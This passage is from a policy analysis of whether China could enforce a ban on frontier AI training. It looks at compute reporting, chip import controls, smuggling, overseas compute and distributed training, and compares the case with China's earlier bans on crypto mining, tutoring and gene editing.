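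They would also have to arrive soon. The October export draft covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If Huawei linked all three Horinger buildings into one cluster, the chips could do that much in about a week at full rated speed, or perhaps three weeks in practice. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger at 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

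Inspectors would find it hardest to establish what the chips are doing. From outside, a data centre that trains new models looks the same as one that runs existing models for users. Its electricity use gives some hints, since training tends to keep all the chips busy around the clock, while demand from users falls at night. But a developer could fill the quiet hours with other work. Reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, also looks much like serving users, because much of its computing goes into producing those attempts. DeepSeek intends to use its Inner Mongolian chips to run models and has no current plans to train on them. Under a ban on training, an inspector would need the records of the software that assigns jobs to chips to confirm that DeepSeek was still not using them for training.

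### What companies already have to report

China's main AI rules do not require companies to report large training runs. Local officials may ask about them anyway, and some existing procedures collect part of this information.

The most detailed reporting requirement comes with a subsidy. Shanghai pays part of the cost of computing that AI companies rent, through "computing vouchers". 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026) requires applicants to list the type and number of chips, the size of the model, the amount of data, and the start and end times to the second for every job they ran. Reviewers can ask to see the original log for any line, and an accountant must check the bills, contracts and bank payments. The sample form describes a company that rented 128 chips for 90 days and used them 88 percent of the time.

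An inspector enforcing a ban on training would want almost exactly the information on this voucher form. The form shows that Chinese officials already know what to ask for, and that companies can produce the records when they are paid to. But only companies that want the subsidy fill it in, and it covers only chips rented from an unrelated supplier, which leaves out work that Alibaba runs on its own cloud. The vouchers also subsidise the training that a ban would forbid. One sample page lists the H100, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China, among the chips that a company might have rented.

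The central government should also be able to learn roughly who plans to train what, at least on imported chips, from companies' applications to buy them. In July 2026 officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers of Nvidia's H200, a chip used for training, if they said how many they needed and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026).

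The State Council could turn these pieces into a reporting duty by requiring every data centre above a certain size to submit Shanghai's list for all its jobs. The software that schedules the jobs already creates these records. A false report would put the data centre's owner at risk as well as the developer, so the duty would be stronger where the two are different companies.

### The September 2025 order on Nvidia chips

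Beijing has used its control over chip purchases several times since 2025. In the week of 15 September 2025, the CAC told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders. Nvidia had designed this workstation card, which can also do AI work, to stay within American export limits. Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) reported that several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of the cards. These companies then told their suppliers to stop all work on the card, according to Engadget's *China reportedly bans tech companies from buying NVIDIA's AI chips*.

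The order therefore changed purchasing within days, without a published rule. It was also narrower than first reported. Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025) noted that the Financial Times, which broke the story, first wrote that the order covered all of Nvidia's AI chips and later removed the word "all". The order was also easy to obey. Reuters reported that same week that several large companies had little interest in the card, which was expensive for what it could do. Their giving it up therefore does not show that they would give up their next AI model.

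The pressure on buyers also did not stop companies from using the Nvidia chips they had. Global Trade Alert (2025), which tracks trade restrictions, dates the first official discouragement of certain foreign AI chips to August 2025. Yet Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba doubled the capacity of its Zhangbei site, which runs on Nvidia's H20, in January 2026. A ban on training would have to cover chips that companies have already bought and installed, and none of these orders did.

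In November 2025 the Chinese government reportedly banned foreign AI chips from data centres with state funding, and in January 2026 it restricted purchases of Nvidia's H200, which Washington had just agreed to license. By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. The United States had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000, but Beijing wanted the rest kept outside the mainland to protect Chinese chipmakers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

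Many of Nvidia's H200 chips went no further than Hong Kong, which has its own customs border. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 were waiting there in early November for permission to enter the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That number may be too high, because Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of the chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, or only 120,000 at $20,000 apiece. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive said that the company was no longer shipping them and gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

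If the figure of 600,000 is right, Beijing was withholding more than seven times Horinger's computing capacity from companies that badly wanted it. This is much better evidence than the September order of Beijing's ability to enforce a ban, because obeying was expensive for the companies. But the government wanted to reduce dependence on American technology, and the companies could expect Chinese chips in exchange, whereas they would get nothing in return for obeying a ban on training.

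The same companies also ordered a substitute. By October 2026 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had placed orders for more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, with a total list price of over $35 billion. The card is less powerful than the H200 and, like the one that the CAC blocked a year earlier, complies with American export limits. Either officials had changed their minds about such cards or the 2025 instruction applied only to the product it named. Informal guidance works fastest when it names a single product, but buyers then switch to another.

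### Smuggled chips

Customs officers and purchasing managers do not see every chip that enters China, because some H200s arrive through intermediaries and indirect routes. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s sold there for more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000), roughly three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Washington does not license for China, cost more than 20 million yuan. The rise in H200 prices suggests that smuggling is too small to satisfy demand, though demand has also grown a great deal.

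Smuggled chips would help a developer train in secret, because no ministry has a record of them, but they use as much electricity as legal ones. A group that bought 1,000 smuggled H200 servers would pay about $900 million and need around 10 megawatts. At a realistic speed, the servers' 8,000 chips would take about seven months to do 10^26 operations. Few groups could raise that much money unnoticed, and an employee could easily reveal the project during those seven months.

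A smaller training run would be far easier to hide. The 3 megawatts that DeepSeek's V3 needed would fit into an existing factory or an ordinary office data centre, with no new construction to trigger an energy review. V3 was among the strongest open-weight models at its release in December 2024, and methods have improved since, so the same equipment would now produce a better model. Controlling electricity would therefore work well against the largest runs but poorly against a group content to stay a year or two behind.

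### Computing rented abroad

Chinese companies also train models on chips in other countries, where Chinese grid companies cannot cut the power. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, loaded the data onto about 300 rented Nvidia servers and trained a model there. If each server held the usual eight chips, they used slightly more chips than DeepSeek had used for V3.

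Beijing's own chip policy gives companies good reason to look for data centre space in South-East Asia. Beijing has told them to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland, but Hong Kong cannot power them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. All 600,000 H200s would need nearly 800 megawatts, more than four times what Horinger uses.

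An order to ByteDance in Beijing would still bind the managers who direct its work in Malaysia. The automatic licences in the October draft would also give the commerce ministry a list of the computing centres that Chinese companies build abroad. A group that rents servers by the hour through a foreign subsidiary would be much harder to reach. Beijing would need help from the government of the country where the chips are, and that government may be earning a lot of money from them.

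### Many small sites and further training

A developer could divide a training run among several buildings, each too small to attract attention. Training normally requires chips to exchange results constantly, and long distances slow this down. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* describes a Chinese research network that links 40 cities and repeats the claim that it achieves 98 percent of the efficiency of a single site, but a data centre contractor's blog post is weak evidence for such a high figure. Researchers have, however, found ways to train with far fewer exchanges, so dividing a run would probably slow it down but not prevent it. The state telecom operators would carry the traffic between the sites, and a steady heavy flow between two warehouses might stand out to anyone looking for it.

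Further training of published models needs even less equipment, perhaps a few hundred chips, or a few dozen for a narrow purpose. Energy reviews, purchase permits and satellites would not detect it. Officials could discourage it by pressing cloud companies to refuse such jobs, but they would have to allow some of it, because hospitals, factories and ministries adapt models to their own work in the same way. A ban that permits adaptation but forbids progress would need a way to distinguish them, and the amount of computation used to train the original model does not provide one.

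### Military and state projects

The armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, not to the State Council. Neither the CAC nor the NDRC could inspect a military computing centre on its own authority. Supercomputing centres and state laboratories would be easier to control, since ministries and local governments pay for them. But their directors could ask for exemptions on national security grounds, and the officials judging the requests would belong to the same system.

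Only Xi could order both sides to stop. Even if he did, a foreign government would have little besides satellite images to check whether they had obeyed. The images could show that a military site was running large cooling towers, but not whether the chips inside were training a model or simulating a warhead.

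## Earlier nationwide bans and why enforcement fades

No country has banned the training of AI models, so evidence on how a Chinese ban would go has to come from other fields. In recent years China has banned cryptocurrency mining and trading, for-profit school tutoring and the creation of gene-edited babies. Officials got visible results within days or a few months each time. Years later, people in China still mine bitcoin on a large scale and pay for forbidden lessons, while nobody there is publicly known to have made another gene-edited baby.

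### Cryptocurrency mining and trading

Computers around the world keep Bitcoin's records by competing to guess numbers, and the winner of each round earns new bitcoins. This work, known as mining, takes warehouses of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which makes it physically more like AI training than anything else China has banned. China's share of the world's mining had already fallen from 75.5 percent in September 2019 to 46 percent by April 2021 as American and Kazakh miners expanded, according to *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021).

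Officials had already considered banning cryptocurrency mining in April 2019, when the NDRC put it on a draft list of industries to eliminate, but the NDRC left it off the final list that November. On 21 May 2021 a higher body, the State Council's Financial Stability and Development Committee under Vice Premier Liu He, promised to "crack down on bitcoin mining and trading behaviour". The cabinet had never targeted mining before, according to the South China Morning Post's *China to crack down on mining of cryptocurrencies*. The committee did not explain how the crackdown would work, and a few days later TechNode's *Crypto mining armageddon* (2021) noted that the authorities had yet to release any specific policy.

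The provinces acted anyway. Inner Mongolia, which had missed its energy targets, had already begun closing mines that spring, and it encouraged residents to report hidden ones. Sichuan, where miners used cheap hydropower, ordered 26 mines to close and told power companies to cut off every mine by 20 June, 30 days after the committee's meeting. Hong Kong Free Press' *Bitcoin dives as China widens crackdown on crypto mining* (2021) quotes a former miner who said working groups came to check that the machines had been switched off and removed.

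Anyone can estimate Bitcoin's total computing power from its public records, so the effect was visible. Global computing power fell by 38 percent in June, roughly the share that China had been contributing, according to *Geographic shift* (Rauchs 2021). It reached its lowest point on 27 June, 37 days after the committee met, at 57 exahashes per second (an exahash is a billion billion guesses). Miners in mainland China reported no activity in July and August.

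As with DiDi, the authorities stopped the activity before they published a rule against it. The written rules came three months later, on 3 September, when the NDRC and ten other bodies issued a notice that banned new mining projects and set out how to close existing ones. The notice prohibited power companies from supplying new miners and made the ban on new projects a criterion in judging how well local governments save energy, according to China's State Council. It also forbade mining under the guise of a data centre, according to the China Justice Observer.

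Other countries gained from the ban almost immediately. Between the end of April and the end of August 2021, the American share of Bitcoin mining rose from 16.8 to 35.4 percent, Kazakhstan's from 8.2 to 18.1 percent and Russia's from 6.8 to 11 percent. Part of the increase came from China dropping out of the total, which raised every other country's share. But American capacity also grew, from 26 to 43 exahashes between June and August. By late December the network's total capacity had almost recovered, so the ban had moved the industry abroad within about six months but done little to reduce it.

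China's reported zero share of Bitcoin mining was probably never true. In September 2021 its share jumped back to 22.3 percent, or 30 exahashes per second. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), nobody could have built that much hidden capacity in a month. The Centre estimates location from the internet addresses that miners show to mining pools, groups that combine computing power and share rewards. It thinks many Chinese miners never stopped and hid behind foreign proxy servers until they felt safer. In January 2022 China still had 21.1 percent.

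The Global Times' *China's top economic planner further regulates virtual currency mining* cited an anonymous industry insider in November 2021 as saying that at least 80 to 90 percent of Chinese mining had closed or gone abroad. The Cambridge data suggest that more remained in China. If the network was about as large in April 2021 as in January, China had roughly 70 exahashes in April, and the 30 that reappeared in September would be more than 40 percent of that.

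Five years after the ban, China is still the third-largest mining country. Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, estimates its share at 12.2 percent in the third quarter of 2026, behind the United States and Russia. That is 115 exahashes, twice the hashrate of the entire global network at its low point in June 2021. Philpot works for Luxor, a company that sells services to miners and uses different methods from Cambridge, so the two series do not make a reliable trend, but neither supports the idea that Chinese mining has ended.

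The electricity involved is considerable. Mining machines sold in the last few years use roughly 20 to 30 joules for every trillion guesses, which gives:

- 115 exahashes per second = 115 million trillion guesses per second
- 115 million × 20 to 30 joules ≈ 2.3 to 3.5 gigawatts

That is at least 13 times the power that Huawei's data centre at Horinger draws. China's grid companies could not have overlooked all of it, although some miners generate their own power and most work at small, scattered sites. Officials in some places probably know about the mining and do not mind. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) suggests that the authorities have tolerated mining in remote parts of coal-rich Xinjiang as long as the operators kept quiet about it.

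In December 2025, some Bitcoin miners in Xinjiang boasted on social media, and inspectors arrived. A former mining executive estimated that at least 400,000 machines had shut down and that the network had lost 100 exahashes per second. But a cold snap had cut power to American miners the same weekend, and most mining pools were back to normal within days. TheEnergyMag estimates the lasting loss in Xinjiang at about 20 exahashes per second and suggests that some miners may have switched off only until the inspectors left.

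The ban on trading followed a similar course. China had closed its domestic exchanges in 2017, but people kept trading on foreign ones. On 15 September 2021 ten bodies, led by the People's Bank of China, the central bank, declared all business in virtual currencies illegal, including services that foreign exchanges offer to mainland residents online. Their *Notice on Further Preventing and Resolving the Risks of Virtual Currency Trading* also made those exchanges' staff in China liable. Huobi, one of the largest exchanges, stopped accepting new mainland customers as soon as the notice became public later that month, and said it would close existing mainland accounts by the end of the year.

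Four years after the 2021 notice, the central bank met with a dozen other agencies and acknowledged that speculation had "resurged", according to its *A Joint Meeting convened to Curb Speculations in Virtual Currency Trading* (People's Bank of China, 2025). In February 2026 eight departments replaced the 2021 notice with a stricter one. The new notice forbids anyone abroad to provide virtual currency services to people in China in any form without authorisation, according to Conventus Law's *China*. It also repeats the promise to terminate existing mining projects, according to Reed Smith's *China's new regulatory framework on RWA tokenisation*, although the government's own 2021 account implied that few remained.

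### Private tutoring

On 24 July 2021 the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the "double reduction" order, which aimed to cut homework and private tutoring. Companies that taught school subjects to children in the nine years of compulsory schooling had to become non-profit organisations by the end of the year. The order also barred them from raising money on stock markets and from teaching at weekends or in school holidays. The education ministry had prepared by setting up a department to supervise tutoring a month earlier, according to the Australian Department of Education. When a copy of the order leaked on 23 July, the three biggest tutoring companies listed in New York each lost more than half their value in a day.

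Closing the centres took longer than cutting off the mines, because there were so many of them.

| Date | Result reported |
|---|---|
| Late October 2021 | 60 percent fewer tutoring institutions in Beijing than in July |
| 21 December 2021 | 83.8 percent of physical and 84.1 percent of online providers gone nationwide |
| End of February 2022 | Physical centres down from 124,000 to 9,728, online providers from 263 to 34 |

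The Beijing figure comes from Caixin Global's *Tutoring institution numbers drop in Chinese cities piloting reform* (2021), the December figures from the Jiangsu Education Department (2021) and the last ones from Zou's *Number of tutoring institutions plummets* (2022). All of them originate with the education ministry, which had a strong incentive to report success. The pace also varied by city. In November 2021, about two thirds of Beijing's providers had closed but only a little over 20 percent of Shanghai's, according to *China launches education industry reforms* (New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, 2021).

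Many of the providers counted as gone had moved into other fields. Nantong, a city in Jiangsu province, had three academic tutoring centres left by late December. Of the 762 others, 491 had closed and 271 had changed fields, according to China Daily (2022). All 25 publicly traded tutoring companies stopped teaching school subjects to primary and middle school pupils. New Oriental, the best known, dismissed 60,000 people and later made money selling goods through live video. The state also took charge of 13 billion yuan (about $2 billion) that parents had paid in advance, according to the Asia News Network (2022).

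Parents had wanted tutoring because examinations decide which children go on to an academic high school and then to a good university, and the order did not change those examinations. Reports of underground lessons had appeared by November 2021, and two years later students were still complaining to police and education offices about unlicensed classes. By then most of the extra teaching took place out of sight inside public high schools, according to Duke University's *After School Tutoring Persists Despite “Double-Reduction” Policy*. Reading the China Dream's *Youthology on Double Reduction*, which draws on interviews with teachers and parents, also describes tutoring and online classes continuing underground.

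Official statistics don't show how much tutoring survived. CGTN (2022) reported a survey of 750,000 teachers, students and parents in which 79 percent of students had no outside academic classes. In 2023 the ministry put spending on legal school-subject tutoring at 40 percent below its old level, according to China Daily's *Gains made in reducing school stress*. Price limits had cut fees by more than 40 percent. If those two figures covered the same lessons, families would have been buying about as many legal lessons as before, which seems unlikely after so many closures. They probably cover different groups of pupils and providers, and neither includes illegal lessons.

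For the first two years, officials enforced the 2021 tutoring order mostly through licences and pressure. The education ministry introduced dedicated penalties only in October 2023, with fines of up to 100,000 yuan, the usual limit for a ministry rule. A year later, the leadership was more worried about jobs and weak consumer spending, and Reuters reported that officials were quietly letting tutoring companies grow again, although the order remained formally in force.

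### Gene-edited babies

The gene-editing case is the closest to a ban on AI training, because scientists do both kinds of work in private. On 25 November 2018, MIT Technology Review revealed that He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, was trying to create gene-edited babies. He then announced that a woman had already given birth to twin girls. His team had edited them as embryos with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. Scientists call such editing heritable because changes made to an embryo can pass to that person's own children.

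China's health ministry had forbidden the genetic manipulation of human embryos for reproduction since 2003. Investigators later found that He Jiankui had forged an ethics approval and recruited eight couples between March 2017 and November 2018. The authorities failed to notice the breach for about 20 months, until a foreign journalist found it and the scientist confirmed it.

Officials moved fast once the news broke. The national health authority ordered an investigation on 26 November, and 122 Chinese scientists published a condemnation the same day. On 29 November the science ministry told the organisations involved to stop the work. The university fired He Jiankui in January 2019. That December a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison, fined him 3 million yuan and convicted two colleagues. Prosecutors charged them with practising medicine illegally because no law made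 it a crime to edit a baby's genes.

The legislature filled that gap by amending the Criminal Law on 26 December 2020. The amendment took effect on 1 March 2021, 27 months after the scandal. Anyone who implants a gene-edited or cloned human embryo into a person or an animal now faces up to three years in prison in serious cases, and three to seven years in especially serious ones. In July 2024 the science ministry published ethical guidelines that rule out any clinical research on heritable editing for the time being.

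The law forbids implanting an edited embryo, a step that requires a state-licensed fertility clinic. Scientists may still edit human embryos in the laboratory if they do not let them develop beyond 14 days, and doctors may still test gene therapies that affect only the patient. He Jiankui went back to research after leaving prison in 2022 and has since proposed new experiments on embryos. A ban on AI training would have to be broader, because it would have to forbid the experiments themselves.

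### How the bans compare

| Ban | Time to visible effect | What survived | Who bore the cost | Did a rival state gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency mining | 30 days from the committee's statement to the power cut in Sichuan, 37 to the network's low point | At least a fifth of world mining by September 2021, about 12 percent in 2026 | Miners, and local governments that sold them power | Yes, above all the United States |
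| Cryptocurrency trading | Days from publication for the large exchanges | Trading through foreign platforms, which grew again by 2025 | Exchanges and their customers | Not clearly, though business moved to foreign exchanges |
| For-profit tutoring | One day for share prices, about three months for most centres in Beijing | Private lessons at home, paid classes in schools, some non-profit centres | Shareholders, teachers, parents who wanted tutoring | No |
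| Heritable gene editing | Four days from the first report to the order to stop | Laboratory work on embryos, gene therapy for patients | Three scientists | No |

Violations of these bans also differed in how they affected other countries. A family that hires a secret tutor does them no harm, and a hidden bitcoin mine in Xinjiang harms them only through the coal it burns. Beijing could tolerate a good deal of evasion of both bans and still call the policy a success. It could not have done that with gene-edited babies, because a second case would have embarrassed the country as much as the first.

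He Jiankui had few imitators in any case, because there was no large market for edited babies and most of the world's geneticists thought the work reckless. Investors abroad may be changing that, since the American start-up Preventive raised $30 million in 2025 to study embryo editing. But the Chinese ban has not yet faced strong demand, and nobody knows whether it would work if it did.

### Why enforcement fades

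*Policy Making in China* (Lieberthal and Oksenberg, 1988) is still the standard account of why orders from Beijing weaken on the way down. Lieberthal and Oksenberg found that authority was split among many ministries and provinces, which had to bargain because few of them could command the others. A ministry has the same rank as a province, so the NDRC cannot simply instruct the governor of Sichuan. Only the Party leadership and the State Council can do that, and their attention is limited.

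The cryptocurrency notices were designed around this problem. Eleven bodies signed the one on mining and ten signed the one on trading, which gave each provincial government overall responsibility within its territory. That leaves enforcement to officials who may want the opposite of what Beijing wants. Local leaders win promotion by attracting investment and meeting growth targets, and a mine or data centre helps them do both.

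Xiao Yi's case shows how far this can go. Xiao was the Party chief of Fuzhou, a city in inland Jiangxi province (not the larger Fuzhou on the coast). In 2017 he led a group of officials to Germany and helped arrange a $1.69 billion deal with a mining company there for what they called a supercomputing service centre. It turned out to be a large cryptocurrency mine, according to TechNode's *Corrupt Chinese official case offers clues on the country's crypto mining ban* (2021).

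Until 2021 Xiao gave local miners public money, loans and help with electricity. At one point mining used a tenth of the city's power. The firm that ran the mine passed as a model big data and cloud computing business, and Xiao told its staff to "put up a performance" when other officials came to inspect. In August 2023 a court sentenced Xiao to life in prison for abuse of power and for taking about 125 million yuan in bribes, as Shen (2023) reported in *Crypto-mining Chinese official given life in prison for scheme involving bribes*. Other local leaders will have noticed the sentence, but they may also have noticed that the scheme ran for four years and that much of the punishment was for bribery rather than for the mine.

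Beijing relies on campaign-style enforcement, short and intense drives ordered from the top, to get past local resistance. The leadership names a priority, and provinces set up working groups and borrow staff from other offices. Officials have to report numbers by a deadline. For a few months, an inspector who would normally hesitate to close a well-connected business has political cover to do so. Then the borrowed staff return to their own jobs, and attention shifts to the next campaign.

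Benjamin van Rooij (2006), in *Implementation of Chinese Environmental Law*, found that such campaigns made the enforcement of pollution rules stricter for a while but had trouble producing lasting compliance. The people they target learn to wait them out. Polluting factories had done this for decades, and miners may have done the same by switching off during the Xinjiang inspections and starting again afterwards.

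The deadlines also affect the numbers that reach Beijing. Local officials benefit from counting a tutoring centre as closed even if its teachers still teach the same children in a flat upstairs. Campaign organisers therefore know less about what survived when they rely more on reported totals.

The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang offers a theory that also covers the leadership's part in the cycle. *High Wire* (2024), Zhang's book on the regulation of China's technology companies, describes a pyramid with the top leaders at its peak, the regulators below them, then the companies, and at the base the users and workers who depend on those companies. The system moves in a cycle:

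1. The leaders favour a growing industry, and regulators who follow their mood leave it alone.
2. Problems build up, but bad news is slow to reach the top.
3. A scandal or a sudden fear leads the leaders to signal that they want action.
4. Agencies compete to show their loyalty and pile on penalties, and the companies have no court or parliament that could restrain them.
5. Investment and jobs suffer, the leaders signal that they have had enough, and the agencies retreat.

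Enforcement therefore swings between laxity and crackdown, with little time in between. For example, the government let the tutoring industry grow for years, wrecked it in a few months, and began to let it recover about three years later, when the economy was weak. The crackdown on Ant, DiDi and other technology companies lasted a little over two years.

Cryptocurrency fits Zhang's cycle only in part. Enforcement has gone up and down, but the leadership has never softened the policy, and it tightened the policy again in 2026. The gene-editing ban has only become stricter since 2018. Zhang's cycle seems to occur only in industries that the leaders miss when they are gone, which was not true of bitcoin or gene-edited babies.

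China's leaders would not want to lose the AI industry, so the theory is more relevant to an AI ban than to some earlier bans. Zhang applied the argument to AI in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). She interprets China's AI rules mainly as a signal of support for the industry and warns that such leniency could lead to accidents, even disasters. If the cycle holds, a crackdown would follow such an accident and would probably be faster and broader than the danger required. Pressure to relax it would follow within two or three years.

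The theory is less useful for predicting dates, because it doesn't specify how long each phase lasts. It also rests mostly on a single wave of regulation between 2020 and 2023. Even so, it is a bigger problem for campaigners who want a pause lasting decades than for those who want an emergency stop. *A Narrow Path*, a treaty plan from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a 20-year moratorium, several times as long as any Chinese crackdown on a valuable industry has lasted.

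### Regulators without independence

*A Narrow Path* would assign enforcement to national regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making", who could stop training runs, withdraw licences and break up companies. Critics reply that China has no such regulators, because its officials have no legal protection if they resist outside pressure.

Under such a regime, a ban could erode without anyone deciding to end it. A regulator might accept a low reported figure for one training run, then overlook a weak safety test, because a local government had asked for patience with its most successful company. After a few years of this, a laboratory could be close to superintelligence while its paperwork still showed that it was following the rules.

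However, a regulator's independence matters less when the order comes from the top leadership. Democracies protect their regulators so that they can act against the wishes of politicians. If China's leaders want the ban, they need a regulator that obeys them. The securities regulator halted Ant's listing, which it had approved only weeks before, because the leadership wanted it halted. A more independent regulator might have hesitated to reverse its decision. China also stopped He Jiankui without an independent regulator.

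This reply works for the first months but is weaker for the years after, because a dependent regulator is only as firm as its superiors, who may change their minds or stop paying attention. It also leaves out that an independent regulator can report when a policy is failing. Officials whose careers depend on the campaign have little reason to report this, and the leaders may be the last to learn that training has resumed.

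Beijing can partly overcome local interference by sending its own inspectors. During the clean-air campaign that began in 2013, governments in the industrial provinces of Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment to protect their factories. This changed only when the central government sent inspection teams that bypassed them. AI would be easier to inspect this way because there are so few important sites.

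Nuclear power is perhaps the more encouraging model. China's nuclear safety regulator sits inside a Party-led ministry and is not independent in any Western sense, but its staff are competent and follow fixed technical procedures, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects in the country under treaty. By most accounts the arrangement works. But it took decades to build, and it supervises an industry that the state wants to expand safely, not one it has promised to stop.

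### What carries over to AI

An AI ban would be easier to enforce than the bans on tutoring and cryptocurrency mining because it would have fewer targets. The education ministry had to deal with 124,000 tutoring centres, and Sichuan had to search for mines in remote valleys. Seven companies train most of China's strongest models, and officials know their founders by name. Large training runs are also harder to disperse, because they need thousands of chips in constant contact, while a mining machine works alone and needs little bandwidth. A miner can split 10,000 machines among 50 sheds at almost no cost, but a developer would lose a lot of speed by splitting up AI chips that way.

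Secret AI training also takes longer to earn money than illegal bitcoin mining or tutoring. A hidden mine earns bitcoin every day, and buyers neither know nor care where it came from. Parents pay an underground tutor at the end of the lesson. A secret training run costs millions and earns nothing until somebody uses the model. Selling access to a surprisingly good model would also lead people to ask where it came from, though the developer could claim to have adapted an old open-weight model, and inspectors would find that hard to disprove.

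China's grid companies can cut off any large user within hours, and the 2021 notice forbade supplying electricity to new cryptocurrency mines. Yet miners have found gigawatts of power in China for years, some of it from local suppliers with more than they could sell. In November 2025 Reuters linked mining's revival to cheap electricity and a boom in data-centre construction in energy-rich provinces, where many of the new AI sites are also being built. The physical means to stop a training run would therefore probably remain in place for as long as an AI ban lasted, but local officials would become less willing to use them.

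The provinces would have far more reason to protect AI than they had to protect bitcoin. Many have published targets for their AI industries and backed them with subsidies, land and shares in the companies, while no province had a published target for bitcoin mining. Xiao Yi had to pass off a mine as a computing centre to help it. A local leader who wanted to shelter AI training would already have a real computing centre, built with Beijing's approval, and would only need to describe the work inside as something else. "Adapting a model for local hospitals" would sound reasonable and might be partly true.

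Beijing could counter this by counting compliance in the assessments that decide officials' careers, as it did for mining. That would work better for AI if Beijing also removed AI investment and output from the same assessments. Otherwise an official who lost points for a hidden training run could win them back with the revenue from it.

Of the three kinds of AI ban, the one on public services would probably turn out like the tutoring ban. The apps would disappear quickly, because companies with licences and shareholders have too much to lose. Demand would remain, since students, programmers and offices have come to rely on chatbots, and people would meet it privately with models they had already downloaded. Officials would report an accurate count of the services closed, but it would not include this private use.

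Like the gene-editing law, a ban on releasing weights would forbid a single act that leaves evidence, and a developer who broke it openly would be easy to identify. But a gene-edited baby requires a fertility clinic, a mother and nine months, whereas an employee could publish weights anonymously from abroad in a few hours with an internet connection. Confiscating a mining machine stops it from mining, but prosecutors could not undo a release of weights, even if they identified and punished the person responsible.

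Because models can be copied, a ban on training would also fade differently from a ban on bitcoin mining. A bitcoin machine in Xinjiang does no more work in its fifth year than in its first. Researchers who kept working on published models during a ban would build on each other's progress and could share each improvement with almost no effort. A small illegal community could therefore get closer to the banned level every year without owning more chips.

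A ban on superintelligence would have to meet a much stricter standard than any of the earlier bans. China could count its 2021 mining ban as a success with a tenth of the industry still running, because each surviving mine did only a small share of the harm. With superintelligence, a single laboratory that carried on could be enough to cause the loss of control the ban was meant to prevent. Even if a training ban reached 90 percent enforcement in five weeks, its success would depend mainly on who was in the other 10 percent and whether any of them had enough chips.

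## What the leadership wants from AI and what it fears

The earlier bans all began with leaders who wanted to stop an activity, but China's leaders have pushed officials to speed up AI development for nearly ten years. Since 2024, official texts have also warned, in more and more prominent places, that AI could escape human control. The leadership would order a ban only if that fear outweighed its long list of written goals.

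### Goals since 2017

The State Council's 2017 plan aimed for China to lead the world in AI by 2030, with a core AI industry of 1 trillion yuan, or 10 trillion including related industries. *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) places China's approach to AI in a longer history of treating science as a main driver of development and state-building.

Xi has presented AI mainly as a contest between countries. In October 2018 he told the Politburo, the Party's leading body of about two dozen officials, that AI was a key lever for gaining the initiative in global technological competition. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) quotes Xi urging scientists to enter the "uncharted zones" of the field. At another Politburo session in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1, he mainly called for self-reliance. He wanted China to build AI hardware and software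 that are "autonomous and controllable", from chips to the basic programs that run on them.

"Controllable" in that phrase means that no foreign government can cut off the supply. At the same session Xi also asked for AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable", where the word refers to the technology's behaviour. Readers of Chinese policy in translation can easily confuse the two meanings.

China is still some way from self-reliance in AI. In a Party magazine in June 2026, Yang Jianlei admits that China has not fundamentally reversed its dependence on foreign chips for advanced training, and that foreign companies dominate the main software frameworks for building models. Yang's essay, part of *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), also faults Chinese researchers for improving on other people's ideas more often than having their own. But Yang expects foreign restrictions to push China towards methods that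 need less computing.

A ban on training would hurt the self-reliance drive by reducing demand for Chinese training chips. The damage might be smaller than it looks because companies also need chips to run models for their users. State Security Minister Chen Yixin put that use at more than 140 trillion tokens a day in June 2026 (tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write). Huawei could keep selling chips for that work under a training ban, but not under a ban on public services.

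The AI Plus plan, which the State Council published in August 2025, has the most specific targets. It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Under the plan, the adoption rate of new smart devices and AI agents should pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, and China should enter a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society" by 2035. It is unclear what counts as adoption, so a phone with a built-in assistant might qualify.

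The five-year plan for 2026–2030, which the legislature approved in March 2026, made this a commitment for the whole government. It orders full implementation of AI Plus and tells officials to seize the "commanding heights" of AI applications in industry, according to People's Daily's *The intelligent economy* (2026). *中国引领人工智能全球治理的三重路径* (2026), by Chen Zhimin in the same newspaper, also lists research goals for the period, including breakthroughs in basic theory, closer links between models, chips and cloud platforms, and an open-source ecosystem. The plan would not legally prevent a change of course, because the legislature's standing committee can approve partial adjustments between annual sessions.

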